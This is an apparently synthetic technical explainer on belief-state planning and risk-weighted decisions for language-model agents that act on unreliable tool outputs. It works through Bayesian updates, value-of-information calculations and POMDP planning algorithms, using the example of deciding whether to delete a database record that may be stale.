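# Belief-state planning and risk penalties for language model agents that act on uncertain tool outputs

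## Why an agent should treat a tool's output as evidence

Belief-state planning is a method for choosing actions when an agent can't observe all the relevant facts. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, revises the probabilities as information arrives, and takes the action with the best expected result. The method comes from control theory and robotics, and in the last few years researchers have begun to apply it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots. An LLM agent runs the model in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading what they return. If a wrong action could do damage, the planner can add a risk penalty, subtracting each plan's expected harm from its expected benefit before comparing plans.

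A tool is any outside program that the model can operate by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a calendar or a company database. Its output can be incomplete, outdated or false. These errors matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent acts on what it reads, and may delete the wrong data before a person can catch the mistake. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, note that agents now make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands.

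### The agent loop

The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as a loop that adds to a history. The model starts with the user's request and a description of each tool, including the arguments it accepts and the format of its replies. At each step, the model reads the history so far and either writes a tool call or finishes with an answer. Software around the model runs the call, which may also change the system the tool acts on, and appends the result to the history.

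This basic loop does not record how far to trust a result. If a tool returns the word "stale", that word enters the history as text and is still there ten steps later with no probability attached. The model may express doubt in its written reasoning, but the loop does not require it to, and does not carry the doubt forward as a number. Long-term memory can make this worse. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), a paper on how agents store observations, existing memory systems turn noisy observations into definite conclusions and lose the uncertainty. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which proposes keeping the probabilities in a separate program, argues that an LLM can also act very differently on two histories that provide the same evidence about the facts, merely because they are worded differently.

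A tool's reply can mislead even when the tool works as its makers intended. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes what the agent sees from what happened on the server and lists four ways the two can differ. A request can time out after the server has carried it out, so the agent receives an error for an action that succeeded. If the request was a payment and the agent tries again, the customer pays twice. A read can return an old value because an update has not yet reached the copy of the data that answers the query. A compound action can complete only in part while the server still returns a success code. Finally, another process can change a record after the agent last read it, so the agent's next action no longer fits the record's current state.

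The same paper observes that common agent designs and benchmarks instead treat a tool's reply as an accurate account of what happened. Researchers have since deliberately corrupted tool outputs to measure how often agents accept false ones.

### A record to delete

Suppose an operator asks an agent to delete stale records from a customer database. A record is stale if nobody needs it any longer, and live otherwise. The agent cannot check this directly, but it can call a status tool, which returns "stale" for one record. The tool is usually right, but it may read an outdated copy of the database and miss a customer who came back yesterday. Deleting a stale record makes the database slightly tidier and smaller, while deleting a live one does lasting harm because there is no backup.

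The agent can delete the record, check again or leave it alone. Checking again takes time and another tool call. Leaving the record alone gives up only the small benefit of a tidier database.

An agent that treats the output "stale" as fact deletes the record, because its instruction covers stale records. An agent that treats the output as evidence becomes more confident that the record is stale, but still considers what the output does not contain before deciding. It needs to estimate how common live records are among those under review, how often the tool returns "stale" for a live one, and how large the harm of a wrong deletion is compared with the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is large enough, even a small chance of deleting a live record outweighs a nearly certain small gain. A further check is worth running only if its result could change the choice, and a check that reads the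 same lagging copy will probably repeat the same error.

Treating a tool's output as evidence takes extra calls and calculations. These would mostly be wasted if the status tool were almost never wrong, or if the operator could restore a deleted record in a minute, because the agent would then lose very little by acting on the output directly. The case for it is strongest where tools err often enough to matter and mistakes are hard to undo.

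### Four sources of uncertainty

The agent in the example can be unsure about the user's intent, the state of the world, the tool's behaviour and its own errors. Distinguishing these is useful in practice because they call for different remedies.

The agent first needs to establish what the operator meant by "stale". The operator may have meant records without a login for a year, or only those of closed accounts, and the agent should ask which, because no database query will reveal it. Even once that is settled, the agent may not know whether this customer still depends on this record, and the answer can change between reading the record and deleting it. In Oh and colleagues' formal model, an agent has full access to the log of past interactions but sees the database behind the tools only in part, through what the tools return.

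Uncertainty about the tool is uncertainty about whether its output matches the world. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the query, consulting an independent source or learning how the tool has performed in the past. Examining its own confidence does not reduce it, because the fault lies outside the model. The remaining source of uncertainty is the model's own errors. It may misread a correct output, pass the wrong record number or lose track of an earlier step. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes a household agent that is told to clean a bar of soap but picks up a soap bottle instead. Low confidence in that action, say 10%, could prompt the agent to ask the user before going on.

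*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty more finely, into five sources: ambiguity in the task, gaps in the model's knowledge, unreliable tools or environments, errors that accumulate from step to step, and errors that pass from one agent to another. The last two describe how uncertainty spreads more than where it begins, and a mistake from any of the four sources listed earlier can spread in either way. The paper's argument for separating sources applies to both lists. Ambiguity calls for a question to the user, missing knowledge for a search, and an unreliable tool for verification, and an agent cannot choose among these from a single confidence score.

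A model's own token probabilities, the numbers it assigns to each possible next piece of text, may be a poor measure of the uncertainty of outside messages. Oh and colleagues ran a preliminary test on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a second LLM plays the user. The probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the user's messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them. The test did not cover tool outputs, though Oh and colleagues expect that these may show a similar gap. They also state that their framework does not deal in depth with unreliable or adversarial observations, and that such settings may need an explicit model of trust in tool outputs.

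### Basic terms

The hidden state is the set of facts that matter for the decision and that the agent cannot see directly. In the example, it includes whether the record is live and whether the status tool is reading an up-to-date copy. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything observed so far. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but allows some chance of the fifth. The paper also explains that remembering only the most likely location is not enough, because a lost robot may do best to look for a landmark, and a single best guess would not show that it is lost.

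An observation model gives the probability of each tool output for each hidden state. For the status tool, it gives the probability that the tool returns "stale" for a stale record and the probability that it returns "stale" for a live one. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these two rates, and the rate for live records determines how many of them the agent risks deleting. Tool reliability, meaning how often the output is correct, is usually uncertain too, in which case it is part of the hidden state along with the facts about the record. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine the observation model with its earlier belief and obtain a new belief.

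Harm is the loss that an outcome causes, counted separately from the benefit of finishing the task. An action is irreversible if neither the agent nor its operator can later undo its effects. This often depends on the surroundings. Deletion, for example, is reversible only while a backup exists. A planner has to weigh harm against benefit, rather than just minimise the chance of harm. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* points out that a person who only wanted to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident would never walk down a pavement. Similarly, an agent that only minimised the chance of harm to the database would never delete anything from it.

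An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true. Of the records it gives a 90% chance of being stale, for example, 90% are stale. Lin and colleagues add that a calibrated probability may still be uninformative. If 70% of the records in a database are stale, an agent that gives every record a 70% chance of being stale is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a safe deletion from a dangerous one. Poor calibration also distorts the estimate of harm. If the agent puts the chance of deleting a live record at one in a thousand when it is really one in twenty, its estimate of expected harm is too small by a factor of fifty, and so is a risk penalty computed from it.

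### From hidden-state control to LLM agents

The general theory goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which deals with processes whose state the controller can observe only incompletely. Kaelbling and colleagues cite him for the result that a properly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the current state. The whole method depends on this result. Operations researchers developed the theory over the following decades.

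In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues presented the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, to artificial intelligence researchers. Their account does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both, so a planner can compare "delete" and "check again" on the same scale. They assumed that the agent has a complete and correct model of its world, and reported that even their improved exact algorithm became impractical beyond roughly fifteen states and fifteen possible observations.

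LLM agents, which appeared from 2022 on, developed differently. Xu and colleagues name TALM, MRKL, Toolformer and ReAct as the early works and say they aimed to teach models to recognise a single intent and format the request correctly. ReAct had the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, as many later agents also did. This early work did not treat the truth of a tool's reply as part of the problem. Researchers later turned to long tasks with many tools, where one bad reply can affect everything that follows.

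Recent work combines the two lines of research. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models the agent loop as a POMDP in which the agent maintains a belief. In one of its examples, a command to turn off the lights works nine times in ten and otherwise changes nothing, because of a network delay or a system error. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains two models together, one that writes the belief as a list of statements with verbal expressions of probability and one that chooses actions. The core collection of 120 papers that Lin, Lan and colleagues assembled contains almost no work on agents from before 2024. None of its agent systems carries out the full Bayesian design, in which every component reports a probability distribution and the system combines them coherently.

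### Kinds of evidence

Some of the support for belief-state planning is mathematical. *Belief-State Engine* starts from four axioms about what counts as a consistent belief and proves six theorems. One is that an LLM which sees only the belief, and never the raw history, acts as a proper policy for the underlying POMDP. Such a proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not that the probabilities are right. A program with a wrong observation model for the status tool would still turn the same wrong belief into the same behaviour every time.

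Researchers can test a model's stated probabilities by comparing them with what turns out to be true, but it is hard to know the truth at each step. Oh and colleagues examined 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that label every turn; most score only the finished run. A low final score shows that something went wrong, but often not whether the cause was a tool output, a misread instruction or a slip by the model.

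In fault injection experiments, researchers deliberately corrupt a tool's output and observe what the agent does. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran one in a simulated environment with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. They compared an ordinary agent with one whose software checked the actual state before it repeated a failed call. Each agent ran 25 times on each of two tasks at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in all. Both agents used the same model and faced the same sequence of faults, so a difference between them must come from the checking software or the instructions that accompanied it. The agent with checking took significantly fewer duplicate actions and completed tasks at a comparable rate. But the researchers had told the ordinary agent to retry without looking at the state first, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would make that mistake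 without this instruction. It also does not show how common such faults are outside the simulation, or how well a stronger model would handle them.

Only observing agents in use can show which faults occur in practice and how much harm they do. Logs and incident reports record real tools and real losses, but without controlling for other factors, several of which usually change at once. Nobody knows what the agent would have done had the output been correct, and published cases include only those that somebody noticed. If an agent deletes a live record and the customer never asks for it, the mistake may go unnoticed because the log shows a successful deletion.

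## Theory: how a belief is updated and used to plan

An agent that treats tool outputs as evidence needs one rule for revising its belief and another for choosing actions based on that belief. The POMDP provides both, given a model of the task. The model lists the possible hidden states, the available actions and the possible observations, which for an LLM agent are tool outputs. In the deletion scenario, the hidden state is whether the record is stale or live, the agent can delete the record, check again or leave it alone, and the tool returns "stale" or "live".

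The transition model, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The observation model, O(o | s′, a), gives the probability of output o after action a leads to state s′. The reward, R(s, a), is the immediate gain or loss from taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent also needs an initial belief.

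*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) shows how the observation model can represent different sensor defects. A noisy sensor might give the right reading 80% of the time in each of two states. A sensor that gives the same reading in both states can't distinguish them, so its readings don't change the belief.

### Predicting and correcting

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and reads output o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

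P(s′ | o, a, b) = P(o | s′, a) × P(s′ | a, b) / P(o | a, b)

In practice this takes two steps. The agent first predicts how the state may have changed, adding up all the ways the world could have arrived at s′:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

It then corrects this prediction. It multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the output in that state, and divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

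b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × b̄(s′) / P(o | a, b)

Suppose 80% of the records under review are stale. The status tool returns "stale" with probability 0.9 if the record is stale and 0.2 if it is live. Calling the tool doesn't change the record, so the prediction step leaves the belief that it is stale at 0.8. When the tool returns "stale", the correction step weights the stale state at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the live state at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Dividing 0.72 by the total of 0.76 gives an updated belief of 18/19, or about 0.947, that the record is stale.

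A second "stale" report raises this to 0.988 if it is independent of the first, meaning that, given the record's true status, an error in one report does not make an error in the other more likely. Odds make the arithmetic easier. The prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of stale, and each "stale" report multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, giving 18 to 1 after the first report and 81 to 1 after the second. A "live" report divides the odds by 8.

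The prediction step matters when the state can change. Suppose the agent waits overnight after the first report, and 5% of stale records become live again by morning because their customers return. The agent's belief that the record is stale falls from 0.947 to 0.900 before it reads anything new, and a second "stale" report then raises it only to 0.976. Without the prediction step, the belief would rise to 0.988, and the agent would estimate the chance of a live record at half the correct value. An earlier version of the algorithm in *Belief-State Engine* omitted the prediction step by accident, and so computed wrong beliefs whenever the hidden state could change.

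A belief can become less certain even after a new observation. Spaan describes a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors. Its sensor detects a door correctly nine times in ten, and its moves vary in length. After sensing one door, the robot is fairly sure that it is at a door but doesn't know which one. It then moves and senses another door, which narrows down its location considerably because of how the doors are spaced. After the next move it senses plain corridor, and the belief spreads out again because the move was imprecise and most of the corridor looks the same.

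### Why the belief can replace the history

The update uses only the previous belief, the latest action and the latest output. If the tool returns "stale" and then "live", the odds go from 4 to 18 and then to 2.25, a probability of 0.692. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, the odds go from 4 to 0.5 and then to the same 2.25. The agent does not need to remember their order as long as the record cannot change between reports.

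The general argument follows from the Markov assumption, under which future states, outputs and rewards depend on the past only through the current state. The belief contains all the information the history provides about the current state, so it also contains all the information the history provides about the future. *Belief-State Engine* adds that any other summary of the history must contain enough information to reconstruct the belief if the agent can update that summary step by step and it predicts states and outputs equally well, so the belief is in this sense the smallest adequate memory.

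An agent needs some memory to act well when it can't tell states apart. In an example that Spaan takes from earlier work, an agent moves between two states that look identical. One action takes it from the first state to the second, and the other takes it back. It earns r for each successful move and loses r for choosing the wrong action. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always knew its state would earn a total of 10. An agent without memory can only repeat one action, which earns at most −8, or choose at random, which earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and earn at least 8.

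### When the tool itself may be stuck

So far we have assumed that the tool's error rates are known. If they aren't, the hidden state should include the tool's condition as well as the facts about the record. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the status tool is stuck and returns "stale" for every record, and that otherwise it works as before. There are now four hidden states, because the record may be stale or live and the tool may be working or stuck.

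The probability of a "stale" output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91 for a stale record and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 for a live one. After one "stale" report, the probability that the record is stale is therefore 0.728/0.784 = 0.929 instead of 0.947. A second report from the same tool raises this only to 0.961, compared with 0.988 for independent reports. The second report adds less than the first because a stuck tool returns "stale" again whatever the record's status.

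| "Stale" reports in a row | Belief that the record is stale, if reports are independent | Same belief, if one tool may be stuck | Belief that the tool is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.929 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.961 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.175 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.285 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.893 | 0.533 |

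After the third "stale" report, each further one lowers the agent's confidence that the record is stale. Even for a stale record, a working tool would return "live" about one time in ten, so a long unbroken run of "stale" suggests that the tool is stuck. A stuck tool's reports carry no information, so the belief moves back towards the prior of 0.8. Three "stale" reports and one "live" report support deletion better than four "stale" reports, with a belief of 0.979 instead of 0.965, because the "live" report proves that the tool isn't stuck.

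In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. In cryptography, some analyses that ignore such failures underestimate the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

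The example still assumes that a working tool's errors are independent across calls. If repeated calls or different tools read the same lagging copy of the database, the model also needs a hidden state for the lag. Otherwise, it will count one error as several pieces of evidence.

### Learning how reliable a tool is

The agent often doesn't know the error rates and has to learn them from experience. The standard way to learn a single unknown rate is with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. In Beta(α, β), α and β act as counts of correct outputs and errors already seen, and the mean, α/(α + β), estimates the probability that an output is correct. Each new verified result adds one to the matching count.

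Suppose the agent is uncertain how often the status tool is right about live records, and starts with a Beta(8, 2) distribution over that rate. The mean is 0.80, which matches the 0.2 error rate used so far. A person then finds that three records the tool marked "stale" are live. The distribution becomes Beta(8, 5), whose mean is 8/13, or 0.62. The next "stale" output for a new record raises the agent's belief that the record is stale from 0.8 to only 0.903, compared with 0.947 before the errors were found.

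The counts also reflect how certain the agent is of its estimate. Beta(80, 20) has the same mean as Beta(8, 2), but after three errors it falls only to 0.78. This certainty also affects what the agent concludes from repeated reports. If the agent is sure that the tool errs on 20% of live records, two independent "stale" reports leave a 1 in 82 chance that the record is live. If its belief about the tool's accuracy is Beta(8, 2), the chance is about 1 in 60, because an error rate above 20% would raise the probability of two wrong reports more than an equally large drop below 20% would lower it.

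All this depends on somebody verifying the outputs. Suppose the agent knows only that the tool returns "stale" for 76% of records. A tool with the stated error rates would do that if 80% of the records were stale, but so would a worthless tool that ignores the records and returns "stale" at random 76% of the time. The agent also cannot count an output as correct whenever it agrees with the agent's belief, because earlier outputs from the same tool shaped that belief. The agent needs outside information, such as a person's judgement or test records whose status is already known. Comparing several tools can also help, but only if the agent knows something about how their errors are related.

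A tool can also change, for example when its makers release a new version or the database behind it starts to lag. If the agent keeps all its old counts, a long good record will hide a recent fault. One remedy is to shrink both counts before adding new results. Halving Beta(8, 2) gives Beta(4, 1), which has the same mean but half the weight. Three errors then lower the estimate to 0.50, instead of 0.62 without halving. Heavy discounting makes the agent forget what it has learned about a tool that has not changed and react too strongly to a few unlucky results. The right rate depends on how often tools change, which the agent must also estimate.

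### Planning over beliefs

Since the belief contains everything relevant in the history, the agent can treat it as the state of a new decision problem, called the belief MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the version of the model in which the agent can see the state, as it can here because it always knows its own belief. But the belief MDP has infinitely many states, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

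Let V(b) be the expected total reward of the best plan starting from belief b. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(bₐₒ) ]

Here bₐₒ is the belief the agent will hold after taking action a and reading output o. The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second is the value of the best plan from the agent's next belief, averaged over the outputs it might read and weighted by their probabilities. The agent chooses the action with the highest total.

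The immediate reward here depends on the agent's belief instead of on the world. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent with a correct model still cannot earn reward just by believing that things are going well, because its beliefs match the true frequencies of the states and the calculated reward is therefore the true expected reward. This argument fails if the model is wrong. An agent with an overoptimistic observation model will expect to do well from deletions that in fact do harm.

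### What a check is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a check raises the expected value of the best plan, before any deduction for running the check. Suppose that deleting a stale record gains 1, deleting a live one loses 30, and leaving the record alone gains nothing. The figure of 30 already includes whatever weight the operator puts on harm relative to benefit. After one "stale" report, the agent's probability that the record is stale is 18/19, so deleting has an expected value of 18/19 − 30/19 = −0.63. Without another check, the agent should leave the record alone.

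The agent can also run one more independent check before deciding. With probability 0.863, the check returns "stale", the belief rises to 81/82 and deletion is worth 81/82 − 30/82 = 0.62. Otherwise, it returns "live", the belief drops to 0.692 and the agent leaves the record alone. The plan "check, then delete only if the output is 'stale'" is therefore worth 0.863 × 0.62 = 0.54. The best plan without this check was worth 0, so the value of information is 0.54, and the agent should run the check if the call costs less than that.

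The agent doesn't need a separate rule to verify before it deletes, because the Bellman equation already weighs the small loss from checking now against the benefit of better choices later. *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the example of medical tests that hurt patients but are useful because they make later treatment possible. As Spaan notes, machine maintenance is a classic POMDP problem for the same reason, since inspecting a machine means stopping it.

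If deleting a live record lost only 2, the check would be worth nothing, because the agent would delete even after a "live" report, when its belief of 0.692 would still slightly favour deletion. If the loss were 100, one more check would also be worth nothing by itself, because one more "stale" report would not justify deletion. Two more checks would be worth 0.56, because two more "stale" reports would raise the belief to 0.997, which is enough to justify deletion. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore not check, while one that plans several steps ahead would account for the value of the two checks together.

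The source of the check also matters. With a loss of 30, deletion requires a belief above 30/31, or about 0.968. If the status tool may be stuck, repeated "stale" reports from it can raise the belief to at most 0.966, which is too low for deletion no matter how many times the agent calls it.

The shape of V explains why information gathered without penalty can't hurt a planner with a correct model. The value of any fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief, because it is an average over states. V is the highest of these lines at each point, which makes it bowl-shaped, with high values where the agent is nearly certain and lower ones in between. A check can lead to several possible beliefs, whose probability-weighted average is the current belief. Because V is bowl-shaped, its average over those possible beliefs is at least its value at the current one.

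### Why exact planning is out of reach

A plan that reacts to outputs is a tree that specifies a first action, then an action for each possible output, and so on. With three actions and two possible outputs, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 trees three actions deep and about 600 trillion five actions deep. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that most trees are worse than some other tree at every belief, so an algorithm can discard them, but the number left eventually grows too large as plans get deeper. Finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

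The number of states grows quickly too. Twenty records, each stale or live, and one tool that may be stuck have 2²¹ possible combinations, about two million. The agent can't handle each record separately, because they share a tool. If the tool returns "stale" for all twenty, that is evidence that the tool is stuck, which lowers the agent's confidence about every record.

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) replaces both calculations with random sampling. The paper's algorithm, POMCP, represents the belief as a collection of particles, each a guess at the complete hidden state. In the deletion scenario, 1,000 particles might consist of 800 stale records and 200 live ones. To update the belief, the algorithm draws particles at random, runs each through a simulator of the tool, and keeps those whose simulated output matches the real one. After a "stale" output, roughly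 720 of the 800 stale particles and 40 of the 200 live ones would match, so about 95% of the kept particles are stale, as Bayes' rule requires. The algorithm keeps drawing until the collection is full again.

To choose an action, POMCP plays out many imagined futures. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle and moves down a tree of actions and outputs. At each point h in the tree it picks the action a with the highest score

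V(ha) + c × √(log N(h) / N(ha))

where V(ha) is the average result of earlier simulations that took that action, and N counts visits. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. Once a simulation leaves the part of the tree built so far, it continues with simple or random choices to get a rough estimate of what follows. After the time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average, reads the real output and continues from the matching branch.

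The method needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. Silver and Veness applied it to a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶, and could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. They proved that, when planning a fixed number of steps ahead, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones if the belief is correct.

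A particle belief can omit rare but dangerous possibilities. If one record in 5,000 is live, a sample of 1,000 particles has about an 82% chance of containing no live record. The planner will then assign no risk to deletion, and no later output can restore the missing possibility. Silver and Veness recommend adding random variation to the particles to counter this loss, but this helps only if the variation can bring back the dangerous cases.

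### Free text as an observation

Tools for LLM agents often return text, and two long replies are rarely identical. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *POMCPOW*, studied the mathematically simpler case of continuous observations, where a simulator practically never produces the same observation twice. Each simulation in POMCP then creates a new branch, and the tree never grows beyond its first layer. A common fix is to limit the number of branches and reuse old ones. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that this leaves each branch with a single particle, so the planner acts as if the next observation will fully reveal the state, whatever action it takes.

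Such a planner never has a reason to take an action just to gather information. In the deletion scenario, it would expect to know the record's status as well after waiting one step as after a check. It would wait, learn nothing, and repeat the same reasoning. More computing time doesn't help, because the search converges on the wrong answer. The flaw is harmless where gathering information is unimportant. Sunberg and Kochenderfer report very good results from the same repaired algorithm on a simulated motorway with dozens of hidden variables.

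POMCPOW keeps many particles in each branch and weights each by how likely the observation would be in that particle's state. A simulator alone does not provide this probability. For text, a developer would have to estimate how likely a particular search result or error message would be if the record were live. A developer can avoid this difficulty by having a program sort each reply into a few categories, such as "stale", "live" and "error". The categories repeat, so the tree can grow, but the program may discard a useful detail or put a reply in the wrong category, and the observation model has to include those errors.

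### A known list of states and a correct model

The theory so far assumes that the agent has a complete list of possible states and knows the probabilities of outputs and state changes. Kaelbling and colleagues call the need to list states one by one a weakness of their methods, and later work has found more compact descriptions. Spaan points out that the agent cannot compute a belief unless it knows the transition and observation models. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot in a mapped building, but they rarely are for an open-ended text task.

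Suppose a record has had no login for years, but a court has ordered the company to keep it. If the agent's list of states contains only "stale" and "live", no output can make it consider a court order, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. The agent will divide all its probability among the listed states and may become very confident in whichever fits least badly. Adding a state for "something else" doesn't fully solve this, because the agent would need to know how likely each output is under that state, and there is no obvious way to estimate that.

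Errors in the observation model do less visible damage. Suppose the agent assumes that the status tool returns "stale" for a fifth of all live records, when the true rate is half. After two independent "stale" reports, the agent would put the chance that the record is live at 1.2%, but the actual chance is 7.2%. The agent underestimates the danger by a factor of six even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

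If an output arrives that has zero probability under the model, the total in the update is zero and the division fails. This can only happen when the model is wrong, so *Belief-State Engine* logs such events for an operator to review. This check misses most errors, because a wrong model usually gives the actual output a low probability rather than zero.

### How much an approximate belief can cost

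If neither the model nor the belief will be exact, the agent's designer will want to know how much value the errors can cost. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, proves an upper bound for agents that choose among a very large number of tools, M, of which only a few, k, are relevant to the task. The agent learns a scoring rule for tools from T steps of experience and acts on an approximate belief. Let ε be the largest gap that ever occurs between the approximate belief and the correct one, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all states. The expected value lost is then at most

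C₁ × k × √(log M / T) + C₂ × ε

plus an allowance for learning from a simplified objective. The first term is the cost of not yet knowing which tools matter. It grows slowly with the number of tools and shrinks with experience. The second is the cost of a wrong belief, and more experience with tools does not reduce it. In Majumdar's analysis the quality of the language model enters only through ε.

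The constant in the second term is

C₂ = K / (1 − γ) + γ × R × L / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward or loss in one step. K and L are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast one quantity can change with another. K limits how much the expected reward changes when the belief changes, and L does the same for the probabilities of the next belief. The squared term makes C₂ very large for long tasks. With K, R and L all equal to 1 and γ = 0.9, C₂ is 100. A two-state belief that is off by one percentage point has ε = 0.02, so the bound allows a loss of 2 when the best possible total is 10. At ten percentage points the bound is 20, which is the whole distance between the best and worst possible totals and so tells the designer nothing. With γ = 0.99, an error of one percentage point is enough to make the bound uninformative.

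The condition on L is also hard to satisfy. From a belief of 0.947, another check leads to either 0.988 or 0.692. From 0.940, it leads to either 0.986 or 0.662. The corresponding outcomes are close, but the two pairs have no value in common. Under the distance measure in Majumdar's condition, two distributions with no shared outcome are maximally different, however close the starting beliefs are, so no finite L exists. Read literally, the theorem therefore does not cover even the deletion scenario. A measure that reflected how close the outcomes are might repair it, but the published proof relies on the stricter measure.

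Majumdar also gives conditions under which the agent identifies exactly the right set of relevant tools despite errors in its belief. The belief error must stay below a threshold proportional to the strength of the penalty that removes irrelevant tools from the scoring rule. In the recommended setting, this penalty weakens as data accumulate, so quadrupling the data halves the threshold. A small but permanent bias in the belief would eventually exceed it.

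Two extensions cover tools that drift and logs that are partly corrupted. If the relevant tools drift over time, the bound on the learner's accumulated loss gains a term that grows with the total drift. If faults or attacks have corrupted part of the log, the learner can divide it into blocks and take the median of their results. This works as long as fewer than half of the blocks are corrupt, but compared with a clean log, the error bound is twice as large when a quarter are corrupt and five times as large at 40%. A status tool that has been stuck from the start would affect every block, so the median would be wrong too.

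## Theory: how a risk penalty trades benefit against harm

A belief gives the probability of each outcome, but to choose a plan the agent also needs a way to weigh possible damage against benefit. The simplest way is to score each plan π as

J(π) = B(π) − λ × H(π)

The agent scores each plan π as B(π) − λH(π), where B(π) is the plan's expected benefit minus the cost of any checks, H(π) is its expected harm, and λ is the risk weight. It computes both expectations from its belief and picks the plan with the highest score. With λ = 0 it ignores harm, and the larger λ is, the more benefit it will give up to avoid a unit of harm. Expected benefit and expected harm add up over the steps of a task, so the agent can plan with the Bellman equation, using benefit minus λ times harm as the reward for each step.

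When benefit and harm are in the same units, λ = 1 gives ordinary expected value and a larger λ adds caution. When the units differ, λ also converts harm into units of benefit. In the earlier deletion example, which had a gain of 1 and a loss of 30, the loss already included this weight. Keeping the weight separate from the loss lets an operator change it without estimating the damage again.

### Delete, check or leave alone

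Suppose that deleting a stale record brings a benefit of 10, deleting a live one brings no benefit and does harm of 100, and a check costs 1. The status tool has returned "stale" once, so the agent assigns a probability of 18/19 to the record being stale.

If the agent deletes at once, its expected benefit is 10 × 18/19 = 9.47 and its expected harm is 100 × 1/19 = 5.26.

The agent could instead run one more independent check and delete the record only if the check returns "stale". The probability that the record is stale and the check confirms it is 18/19 × 0.9 = 0.853, which gives an expected benefit of 8.53, or 7.53 after subtracting 1 for the check. The probability that the record is live but the check returns "stale" is 1/19 × 0.2 = 0.0105, so the expected harm is 1.05. Leaving the record alone has no benefit and no harm.

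| Plan | Expected benefit minus cost of checks | Expected harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 9.47 | 5.26 | 9.47 − 5.26λ |
| Check, then delete only if the check returns "stale" | 7.53 | 1.05 | 7.53 − 1.05λ |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting at once and checking first have equal scores when 9.47 − 5.26λ = 7.53 − 1.05λ, which gives λ = 1.95/4.21, or about 0.46. Checking first and leaving the record alone have equal scores when λ = 7.53/1.05, or about 7.15. The agent deletes at once when λ is below 0.46, checks first and deletes only if the check supports deletion when λ is between 0.46 and 7.15, and leaves the record alone when λ is above 7.15.

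Each boundary is the benefit given up per unit of expected harm removed. Checking the record gives up 1.95 units of benefit: 1 for the call and 0.95 on stale records that the check reports as live. It removes 4.21 units of expected harm, so the lower boundary is 0.46. Leaving the record alone gives up a further 7.53 units of benefit to remove the last 1.05 units of harm, so the upper boundary is 7.15.

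The upper boundary depends on what further checks the agent can run. If it can run a second independent check, also for 1, it should require two confirmations before deleting once λ exceeds about 2.04, and it should give up on deletion only above 27.6. Repeated calls to a tool that may be stuck help much less. Deletion is worthwhile only when the odds that the record is stale exceed 10λ to 1. With the possibly stuck tool from the previous section, getting "stale" on every call never raises those odds above about 28 to 1, so no number of such reports justifies deletion when λ is above 2.8.

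### Expected harm, bad tails and ignorance

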